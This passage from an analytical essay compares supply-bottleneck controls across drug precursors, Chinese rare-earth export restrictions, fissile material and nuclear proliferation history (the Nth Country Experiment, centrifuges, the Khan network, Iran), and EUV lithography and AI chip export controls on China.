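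The 1995 result relies mainly on changes over time in one state, so something else in the drug market could have caused part of the fall or the recovery. But other research also found large effects. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, an editorial on a study by Cunningham and Liu, reports that hospital admissions in three western states fell sharply after each of three precursor controls, in 1989, 1995 and 1997. A government may therefore be able to gain several short delays by restricting each new source as it appears.

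By 2023 researchers had evaluated 37 precursor interventions against several drugs. Fourteen had worked, for periods ranging from months to seven years, so eighteen months is not a standard duration. The ones that failed had often restricted chemicals that producers did not use, or had closed only small laboratories. Brookings (2024) adds that today's synthetic drugs are harder to control partly because producers can choose from many substitute precursors.

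### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers, catalysts and many electronic parts. The ores are not especially rare, but separating the metals from one another is difficult and polluting, and China does most of it. China has restricted exports twice, and the second round of restrictions seems to have hurt buyers much more than the first.

In 2010 China mined more than 90% of the world's rare earths. It cut its export quota sharply that year, and in September traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo. Prices had risen to many times their earlier level by the middle of 2011 but fell steeply by the end of 2012. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China abolished them the next year.

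The restriction's effect faded for reasons consistent with Olson's work. Much of the demand came from uses that could shrink, such as polishing glass, and manufacturers found ways to use less. Smugglers moved material outside the quota. The quota covered the metals and their compounds but not finished magnets, so foreign companies could still buy Chinese magnets.

High prices also attracted new suppliers. Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian mining company, and the American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California. Prices then fell. Lynas survived, but Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015. A rival supplier can therefore help break a monopolist's hold on a market and then fail because the competition lowers prices. When buyers no longer fear a shortage, few will pay extra to keep a second source open.

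Supply outside China remained small, especially for the heavier rare earths. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. They included dysprosium and terbium, which help the magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles keep their strength at high temperatures. The rule also covered magnets containing the listed elements. Within weeks some car factories were short of parts, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for about a week in May.

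The formula would not have predicted this from China's market share alone. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining at more than 90%, which would less than double the buyer's cost at σ = 5. But China's share of the heavier elements was closer to 100%, and in the first few weeks a carmaker could hardly substitute at all, so a missing magnet, however cheap, left a motor missing and the car unfinished.

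China had also chosen a better control point than in 2010. It restricted a narrower set of elements with fewer sources elsewhere, and it included magnets, which buyers had used to avoid the earlier quota. Officials could use licences to approve one customer and delay another. Applicants also had to explain who would use the goods, so officials gained information as well as leverage, which resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

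In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, including rules for products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year in November, after a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, and on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A separate ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also on hold, according to the state-run Global Times (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

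| Chinese control | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licences | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 expansion | Five more rare earths, some processing equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 2024 ban on strategic metals for the United States | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
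| 2024 ban on military sales to the United States | Dual-use goods for military users or purposes | In force |

Nobody yet knows how long buyers would take to recover from the broader controls, because China suspended them before buyers had to adapt. The April licensing requirement has lasted about twenty months, but China has approved some exports under it, so it does not show how long a complete cut-off would remain effective either.

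A lasting recovery will probably be slower for rare earths than in the other two cases. German firms already had the skill and most of the machines, and drug producers could get the same chemicals through another channel. A country that wants to replace Chinese rare earths has to build mines, separation plants and magnet factories, and train people to run them. New mines alone will not help much if the ore still has to go to China for refining.

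Investors also have to worry that China will flood the market just as their plants open. In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to solve this problem by taking a stake in MP Materials, which now runs the Californian mine, and guaranteeing it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee makes American supply more expensive in ordinary times, but it may keep the company in business if Chinese rare earths become cheap again.

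## Fissile material and weapon designs

Every nuclear weapon in the 81 years since the first nuclear test has needed fissile material, so the bottleneck argument's premise of necessity has held. Buyers who lost access to Chinese rare earths could redesign a motor or help pay for a new mine, but nobody has found a similar way around fissile material. The premises about cost and detection have held less well. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb earlier than American analysts thought its uranium supply would allow, and from the 1970s cheap new centrifuges let much poorer countries enrich uranium in secret.

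Governments also tried to keep weapon designs secret, so the history of both efforts can show which control point was better.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", their name for the next state to build a bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The following spring the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out how much of an obstacle designing a weapon would be to such a country.

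Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a credible weapon that would give a small country some influence abroad. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use open literature and unclassified computer support but no secret documents. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because a facial expression might have told them their design was on the right track. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the record.

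The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three years, but only about three person-years of effort. After the final briefing, James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told Dobson and Selden that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, the official finding was that essentially no secrets remained in designing nuclear weapons.

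Frank was more cautious and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought stolen blueprints would convey less understanding than people assumed. Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi considered so important. The experiment showed that secrecy about designs would not stop a competent state, but it did not show that a design was most of what such a state needed.

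Livermore's cost estimates suggest that design was a small part of the cost of a weapons program. C. R. Henry, who prepared them, found that the major expense was producing plutonium. The plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. If each physicist cost the laboratory $50,000 a year, a high figure for the 1960s, the design cost $150,000, or one four-hundredth of the cost of building the plants.

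### Why material was the stronger control point

Officials can weigh fissile material, lock it up and make it unusable in a bomb, but they cannot do any of this with a weapon design. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms out of Kazakhstan, which had inherited it from the Soviet Union.

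The rules for nuclear trade also concentrate on material and the means of making it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules for nuclear exports in 1978. The group extended the rules to dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors learned how much Iraq's weapons programme had bought abroad.

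Controlling material is most effective against groups that are not states. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that without fissile material there can be no nuclear explosion and therefore no nuclear terrorism. His colleague Matthew Bunn tracked for years how well countries guarded their stocks and urged governments to secure or remove the most vulnerable stocks. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that a well-financed terrorist group could make a basic weapon, but only if it acquired the material. It called securing that material the greatest nonproliferation priority.

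A terrorist group can hardly build an enrichment plant or a reactor, so it has to steal or buy fissile material. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, looked for uranium in Australia in 1993. It never got a nuclear weapon, but in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Denying a group one weapon may therefore lead it to another, much as some methamphetamine users turned to other drugs.

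This policy also requires extremely good security everywhere. The world's stock of highly enriched uranium is roughly 1,200 tonnes. If thieves took a thousandth of it, they would have 1.2 tonnes, enough for nearly fifty bombs by the IAEA's 25-kilogram yardstick.

### The uranium monopoly

The first attempt to control fissile material began with ore. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to the world's uranium and thorium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), led the effort. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that Groves sent geologists around the world and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1945 the Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo.

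*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, a letter dated 3 December 1945, reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of uranium output from producing countries. Its figures for undeveloped deposits were less reassuring.

| Source of uranium | Trust nations | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial use | 60% | 40% (Sweden) |
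| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |

Groves concluded that Russia's resources were "far inferior" and that it probably could not use them unless it completely disregarded the cost of production. Stalin's government was willing to disregard the cost, and it tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years after the letter.

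The 97% figure covered existing mines, but the Soviet Union needed only enough uranium for a bomb programme, not a large share of world output. Groves assumed a programme needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. In 1945 Soviet scientists found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. Yulii Khariton, one of those scientists, later recalled that the head of the Soviet programme thought the find had saved about a year.

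The Trust's estimates also relied too heavily on assumptions about territory that few geologists had explored. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium, while the best ore under American control contained 50% or more. At 1%, miners have to process fifty times as much ore for each tonne of uranium as they do at 50%, which is expensive but possible. Mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, under Soviet control after the war, supplied most of the early ore, and the Soviet programme had enough by 1948.

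American analysts trusted the ore estimate so much that they discounted evidence against it. In 1946 and 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that it was shipping large amounts of a chemical used in refining uranium to the Soviet Union. The shipments were large enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts argued that known Soviet ore reserves could not support such a large programme, and kept their estimate. In October 1946 the CIA's forecasting office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that forecast five days before the test.

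Groves's prediction that the Soviet Union would need 20 years was even less accurate. Ore was only part of his reasoning. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that American industrialists told Groves in 1945 that Soviet factories lacked the necessary skilled workers and precise tools. A senior DuPont official said the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like the one that made America's plutonium. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, gave a much better estimate of at least four or five years, assuming the Soviets already had the basic plans.

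Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The Soviet Union started its first plutonium production reactor in June 1948 and tested a bomb fourteen months later. Secrecy about the design had therefore failed before the United States used the weapon, while the lack of fissile material delayed the Soviet programme by about four years. Most of that time probably went on building industrial plants, and the shortage of ore may have added a year or two. The monopoly on ore still had some value, but far less than Groves had expected.

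### Why centrifuges are hard to find

After 1949 the material was still difficult to make. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the type needed for a bomb, and separating it took enormous factories. The American factory at Oak Ridge separated it by gaseous diffusion. In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, notes that the plant employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A rival that could afford such a factory would still find it hard to hide.

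The gas centrifuge removed both obstacles. Manhattan Project engineers tried centrifuges but gave up on them because the machines kept breaking down. After the war, German and Austrian prisoners helped the Soviet Union make them work. The Soviet Union kept the project secret, but one of the prisoners, an Austrian named Gernot Zippe, remembered how the centrifuge worked. He briefed American officials in 1957 and then reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia.

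*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) estimates that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a catering business, while a gaseous diffusion plant uses about 10,000. Nearly all that electricity ends up as heat, so diffusion plants stand out on infrared images, unlike centrifuge plants. A centrifuge plant can also look like any other factory, and it leaks so little gas that instruments cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors are unlikely to find one unless they already know where to look.

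Centrifuges are also a problem in plants that inspectors do visit. A plant that makes reactor fuel can begin making bomb material within days, which leaves governments little time to respond to an alarm. A plant large enough to supply a single commercial reactor could make enough bomb material for dozens of weapons a year.

Governments can't simply ban gas centrifuges, because they are also the cheapest way to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. Enriching uranium at home usually costs more than buying fuel abroad, but the difference adds little to the price of electricity. Wood and colleagues calculate that paying three times the market price for enrichment would add less than 10% to the final cost of a country's nuclear power. A government can reasonably describe that extra cost as insurance against being cut off by a foreign supplier, even if it has another reason for building the plant.

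### What American officials expected in 1960

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, saw the problem early. In February 1960 its contractor Union Carbide concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives the contractor's estimates of how long different countries would need, and the revised figures from 1964.

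| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with such knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | About 8 years, with outside help | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

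The 1964 figures imply that keeping American know-how secret would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. The estimates for a non-industrial country depended on help from abroad, so export controls mattered more there. A contractor made these forecasts before it had seen another country try, and the large revision after four years suggests they were very uncertain.

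The task looked easier after the AEC paid Union Carbide to develop centrifuges and connect them into a working system. According to Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people did so within 15 months and learned to make all the parts in-house. That is under 19 person-years, about six times the effort that went into the Nth Country design. A poorer country would have needed longer, because the team could draw on Zippe's work and American industry, but developing the machines no longer took an effort on the scale of a national industry.

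West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges openly for commercial use, and the AEC wanted them to classify their work. An AEC official estimated in 1960 that another 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills. The State Department feared that West Germany would refuse, because secrecy might make its neighbours suspect a weapons programme. AEC staff recognised that classification could protect only the latest improvements, so they also recommended safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

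### The Khan network

In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for the European enrichment consortium Urenco, copied centrifuge blueprints and took them home. India's nuclear test had given Pakistan a strong reason to want its own bomb. Khan used contacts in Europe to buy the parts and equipment for a secret plant at Kahuta. According to the National Security Archive, the United States and its allies made only a half-hearted effort to slow the programme because they had other Cold War priorities.

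Pakistan probably had enough material for a bomb about ten years after Khan returned. Union Carbide's longest estimate for a non-industrial country with outside help was nine years, so supplier controls may have added little delay. But the controls were weak at the time, and the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Stricter enforcement might have delayed Pakistan longer.

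Khan then sold the technology abroad. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987, and Libya and North Korea also obtained help. Iraq turned down an offer because it suspected a trap. The earlier controls had assumed that countries with advanced technology would be friendly to the United States and want to stop the technology from spreading. By the 1990s Pakistan, which had got around the controls, was supplying other countries.

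Libya's case allows a direct comparison of the two control points, because Khan's network sold it both centrifuge parts and a weapon design. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 and handed the design to the United States. It had the plans for a bomb but was never close to having one, because it never managed to enrich enough uranium.

Making the parts work was therefore much harder than buying them. Iran began testing its first complete set of 164 connected centrifuges in April 2006, nineteen years after it received the blueprints. It had suspended enrichment during negotiations, but that accounted for only about two years of the delay.

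### Kemp's argument that the barrier has gone

Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, even without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He relied on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said he had also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

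His explanation is that the centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. Making it required the most advanced tools of the 1950s, but many countries could buy or build such tools by the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. He estimated that a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, which nearly any government could afford.

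In the shelf-life formula, that would mean the control had already expired. Kemp concluded that policy should turn to the reasons states want nuclear weapons, though he did not propose abolishing export controls. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes his proposal as rebalancing policy that depends too much on restricting supply.

The argument has two weaknesses. The sample includes only the twenty countries that chose to develop centrifuges, several of which, such as Italy and Sweden, were rich and industrialised. Countries that considered the project and decided it was beyond them would not appear in it. The $20 million covers only the plant, not failed attempts, uranium or the rest of a weapons programme. Kemp acknowledged that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had lacked this ability.

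Laser enrichment may weaken the barrier further. According to Acton, few people even in the nuclear industry paid attention when General Electric acquired the rights to an Australian laser process in 2006. Earlier laser projects failed, and this one may also fail. If it succeeds, controls designed around centrifuges would be of little use against it.

### Why later weapons projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that countries that started nuclear weapons projects later succeeded less often and took longer, the opposite of what we would expect if technology were the main barrier. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* quotes his count: all seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten that began later had done so. The average time to success rose from about seven years to about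 seventeen.

The count depends on what qualifies as a dedicated project. It leaves out Nazi Germany's wartime research and Sweden's work in the 1950s and 1960s, neither of which produced a bomb. If the starting date had no effect on success, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes is about 0.6%. Counting Germany and Sweden as early failures raises the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one to about 5%. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that the pattern holds under other ways of coding the cases. It probably does, but the evidence is weaker than the original count suggests.

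Hymans blames poor management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (reviewed in Hibbs 2013), he argued that leaders in countries with weak institutions interfere with their scientists, demand quick results and reward loyalty over competence. Most early projects were in countries with strong scientific institutions, whereas many later ones were in dictatorships that treated scientists badly. Even if a centrifuge is simple enough for almost any country to build, a badly run organisation may find it too difficult.

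The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch gave more credit to supplier controls. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), she argued that they slowed weapons programmes even without stopping them. A state that could no longer buy a complete facility had to assemble one from parts, often bought through middlemen, or develop the technology itself. Both routes took time and led to mistakes. In 1978, for example, France withdrew from a deal to build Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium, which left Pakistan more dependent on Khan's centrifuges.

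Hymans's and Koch's explanations for why weapons projects slowed down are difficult to separate statistically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and the suppliers organised a few years later, just as the countries starting projects became poorer and less well governed. Any of these changes could explain the slowdown. The two explanations may also depend on each other, since a well-run programme can cope when a supplier refuses to sell it a part, while a badly run one may lose years. Kemp similarly says that technology barriers can worsen a state's internal problems.

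### Material, competence or motive

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than Kennedy feared there would be by the 1970s. To help explain why, the table lists several countries that could have built a bomb or tried to, with a judgement about what mattered most in each case.

| Country | Access to material | Outcome | Likely deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, mostly stored abroad | No weapon | Motive |
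| Italy and Sweden | Developed centrifuges | No weapon | Motive |
| South Africa | Built its own enrichment plant | Six weapons, later dismantled | Motive, both in building and in giving up |
| Pakistan | Made its own with stolen plans and foreign parts | Weapons | Strong motive and weak enforcement |
| Libya | Bought centrifuge parts | No weapon | Competence |
| Iraq before 1991 | Tested a centrifuge but had no working plant | No weapon | Competence, then war |

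Lack of motive best explains why many rich countries never built nuclear weapons. They could have made the fissile material long ago, but many risked losing alliances or trade if they built a bomb. Kemp notes that most states with centrifuges stopped short of weapons and seemed satisfied with having the option. This is strong evidence that controls alone did not limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since they did not deny these countries anything essential.

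For poorer states that badly wanted a bomb, material and competence mattered much more. Libya and Iraq both failed before they had a reliable way of making the material. No state that wanted a bomb and had enough material is known to have failed because it could not design one. Material was therefore the better thing to control, even though the controls were imperfect.

The difficulty of getting a bomb also affects how many governments think it worth trying. A government that faces invasion may accept fifteen years of work and the risk of sanctions, while one that mainly wants prestige may give up. Supplier controls probably had their greatest effect on governments that mainly wanted prestige, some of which never started a programme and so are not counted among the controls' successes.

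A delay can also last long enough for a government to stop wanting a bomb. Libya spent years failing to make its centrifuges work, and in that time its leader decided that better relations with the West were worth more than a bomb. A better-run programme might have succeeded in the 1990s, before diplomats could negotiate an end to it.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran has had centrifuge technology for 39 years and has no known bomb. Inspections, sabotage, the killing of its scientists and its own decisions have all played a part, so the case does not show how long any one of them can delay a country. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003 but continued to develop enrichment. Iran then remained close to having a bomb without building one.

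Israel and the United States tried to remove the material by force in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA's last estimate of the enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. It was enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, and would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency could not establish the stock's size, composition or location.

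Inspectors also do not know exactly where to find an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026 saying that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a network of tunnels that the strikes had targeted. The war has worsened the detection problem that Wood and colleagues described.

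Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end it. The draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, which would make it much harder to use in a weapon, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief repeated in November that the uranium would not leave the country. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear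 power station.

The bombing destroyed expensive equipment, but Iran has already learned how to build and run centrifuges. Like the German bearing makers after Schweinfurt, its engineers would be rebuilding an industry rather than starting one. Iran also did most of the enrichment work for a first bomb when it produced its existing uranium stock, so a small hidden plant might be enough to finish the work. Renewed bombing could delay Iran again if intelligence agencies found the plant, but the attacks have probably given its leaders a stronger reason to want a weapon.

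## Chipmaking tools and chips

Iran can rebuild a bombed enrichment plant because its engineers already know how to make centrifuges. Chinese engineers, by contrast, have not yet built an EUV lithography machine that prints working chips, and since 2019 the United States and its allies have kept China from buying one. The United States also restricts China's access to the AI chips that depend on these machines, so the two controls can be compared over the same years and against the same country.

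### How an EUV machine prints a chip

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light that determines where the wires and transistors will go. An EUV machine does this in five steps:

1. A laser hits tiny drops of molten tin, 50,000 of them a second, and turns them into a plasma so hot that it gives off extreme ultraviolet light.
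2. Mirrors collect the light and direct it at a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer.
3. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern and focus it on the wafer.
4. The light alters photoresist, a coating on the wafer, wherever it lands. Other machines later wash away part of the coating and etch the silicon underneath.
5. The machine moves the wafer a short distance and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface.

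EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best DUV machines, so it can draw much finer lines. But nearly every material absorbs it, including air and glass. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV machine uses lenses, as a comparison by the market research firm TrendForce (2025) explains.

Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of EUV light. After ten mirrors less than 3% is left, so the source must be extremely powerful for the machine to print wafers fast enough to pay for itself. A laboratory can produce EUV light many years before it has a source that a factory could use.

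### Why only ASML makes them

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML depends on a network of 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. Some suppliers, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, led the world in their specialities before EUV development began. ASML has tied its most important suppliers to itself. It owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, it bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013, and its contracts forbid core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else.

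An industry consortium began commercial development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1997, and ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and a machine for volume production in 2017. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started using EUV commercially in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 23 years after the consortium began its work.

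ASML spent much of that time turning a working machine into one that chipmakers could run at a profit. It could not do this alone, because many faults appear only when a factory runs thousands of real wafers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the project going, and a TSMC director described TSMC's and ASML's engineers as "one team". ASML's Japanese rivals, Canon and Nikon, never reached that stage.

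A newcomer needs the same help from chipmakers, but a factory that can buy from ASML loses money by running worse tools. Unlike design complexity, which slows down every toolmaker, this obstacle applies only to the company that comes second.

### The machines stayed out and the chips got in

In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China. The ban has stayed in place, and no EUV machine is known to have entered China since.

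US rules on selling AI chips to China have changed at least five times. In October 2022 the government stopped sales of the most powerful ones. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, then sold versions just below the limit, and a year later officials tightened the rule. In April 2025 they began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply, but within months they agreed to let sales resume. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200. A year later, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the government was still allowing H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips.

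Smugglers have also moved chips without a licence. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over possible export violations. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Chinese companies may also be able to rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which doesn't require moving them across the border.

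Much of this contrast comes from the same traits that made Cold War supercomputers easier to track than workstations. ASML makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year, while a smuggler can carry several AI chips in a suitcase.

Politics also explains some of it. The EUV ban costs a Dutch company sales, while the chip rules cost sales for Nvidia, an American company that lobbied hard against them. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting one of Banks's bills. The rule changes therefore don't show that chips are physically hard to withhold. The smuggling is better evidence, but nobody knows how many chips got through, and the $3 billion that Stewart inferred from Malaysian trade data is only a rough estimate.

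### Printing fine lines with older machines

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by the American think tank AEI, describes how SMIC made and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. SMIC used immersion DUV machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and exposed the most demanding layers several times.

If two lines are too close together, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres blurs them into one. Chipmakers can avoid this through multi-patterning, which means splitting the pattern into two or more looser ones and printing them in turn, with the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one, so more chips come out defective.

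AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%. If the cost figure is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, a working chip would cost SMIC about six times as much as it costs TSMC. TSMC could not stay in business at that cost, but a government that wants its own supply of AI chips might well accept it. AI Futures Project doubts that SMIC has reached a viable yield at 5 nanometres at all, so 7 nanometres is the more reliable measure of what SMIC can do.

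China bought ASML's immersion machines legally, and in 2024 Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of the company's sales of these machines and more than a third of its total revenue. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict some of them, but the Dutch introduced their controls in stages, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stockpile. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older immersion models from Washington only on 7 September 2024. The controls focus largely on the buyer and the declared use, so a company that says it will make ordinary chips may receive a machine that can also make advanced ones.

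AEI assumed that China received about 90 of the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops. AEI concluded that these 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, wanted 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon at the centre of a chip. AEI concluded that China's whole fleet of machines could almost certainly print that many.

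On these numbers, Huawei's main problem does not seem to be a shortage of immersion machines. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and 20% of them work, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers to get 1.6 million working dies. A 7-nanometre chip takes about 80 lithography steps. If 12 of them need four exposures each and the rest need one, each wafer needs 116 exposures. Five machines could make all of these exposures in a year at AEI's theoretical speed, and about twenty could do it at a quarter of that speed.

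AI Futures Project sees the supply of immersion machines as more of a constraint. It argues that until China makes good ones itself, it can expand 7-nanometre production only by importing more. That could be right if most of the machines already in China are in factories that make memory or ordinary chips. But AI processors also need advanced memory and packaging, which AEI calls the other two bottlenecks, and SMIC needs etching and inspection tools that the United States restricts. Any of these could be holding Huawei back.

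Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but these sales are a poor guide to its future output because most of the processors used dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. As that stock runs out, Huawei's output will depend on what SMIC can make. AEI estimated China's capacity in early 2026 at only 1% to 2% of the American-led chip industry's.

SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips three years after the EUV ban began, so the premise that the capability needs EUV was false for those chips. The ban has been effective for longer against chips with smaller features and against production in large volumes.

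### Machines built in China

China has tried to build its own lithography machines since at least 2002, when the state-backed company SMEE was founded to do so. SMEE built a prototype machine for making 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but sold almost none of these machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a domestic machine in its factory.

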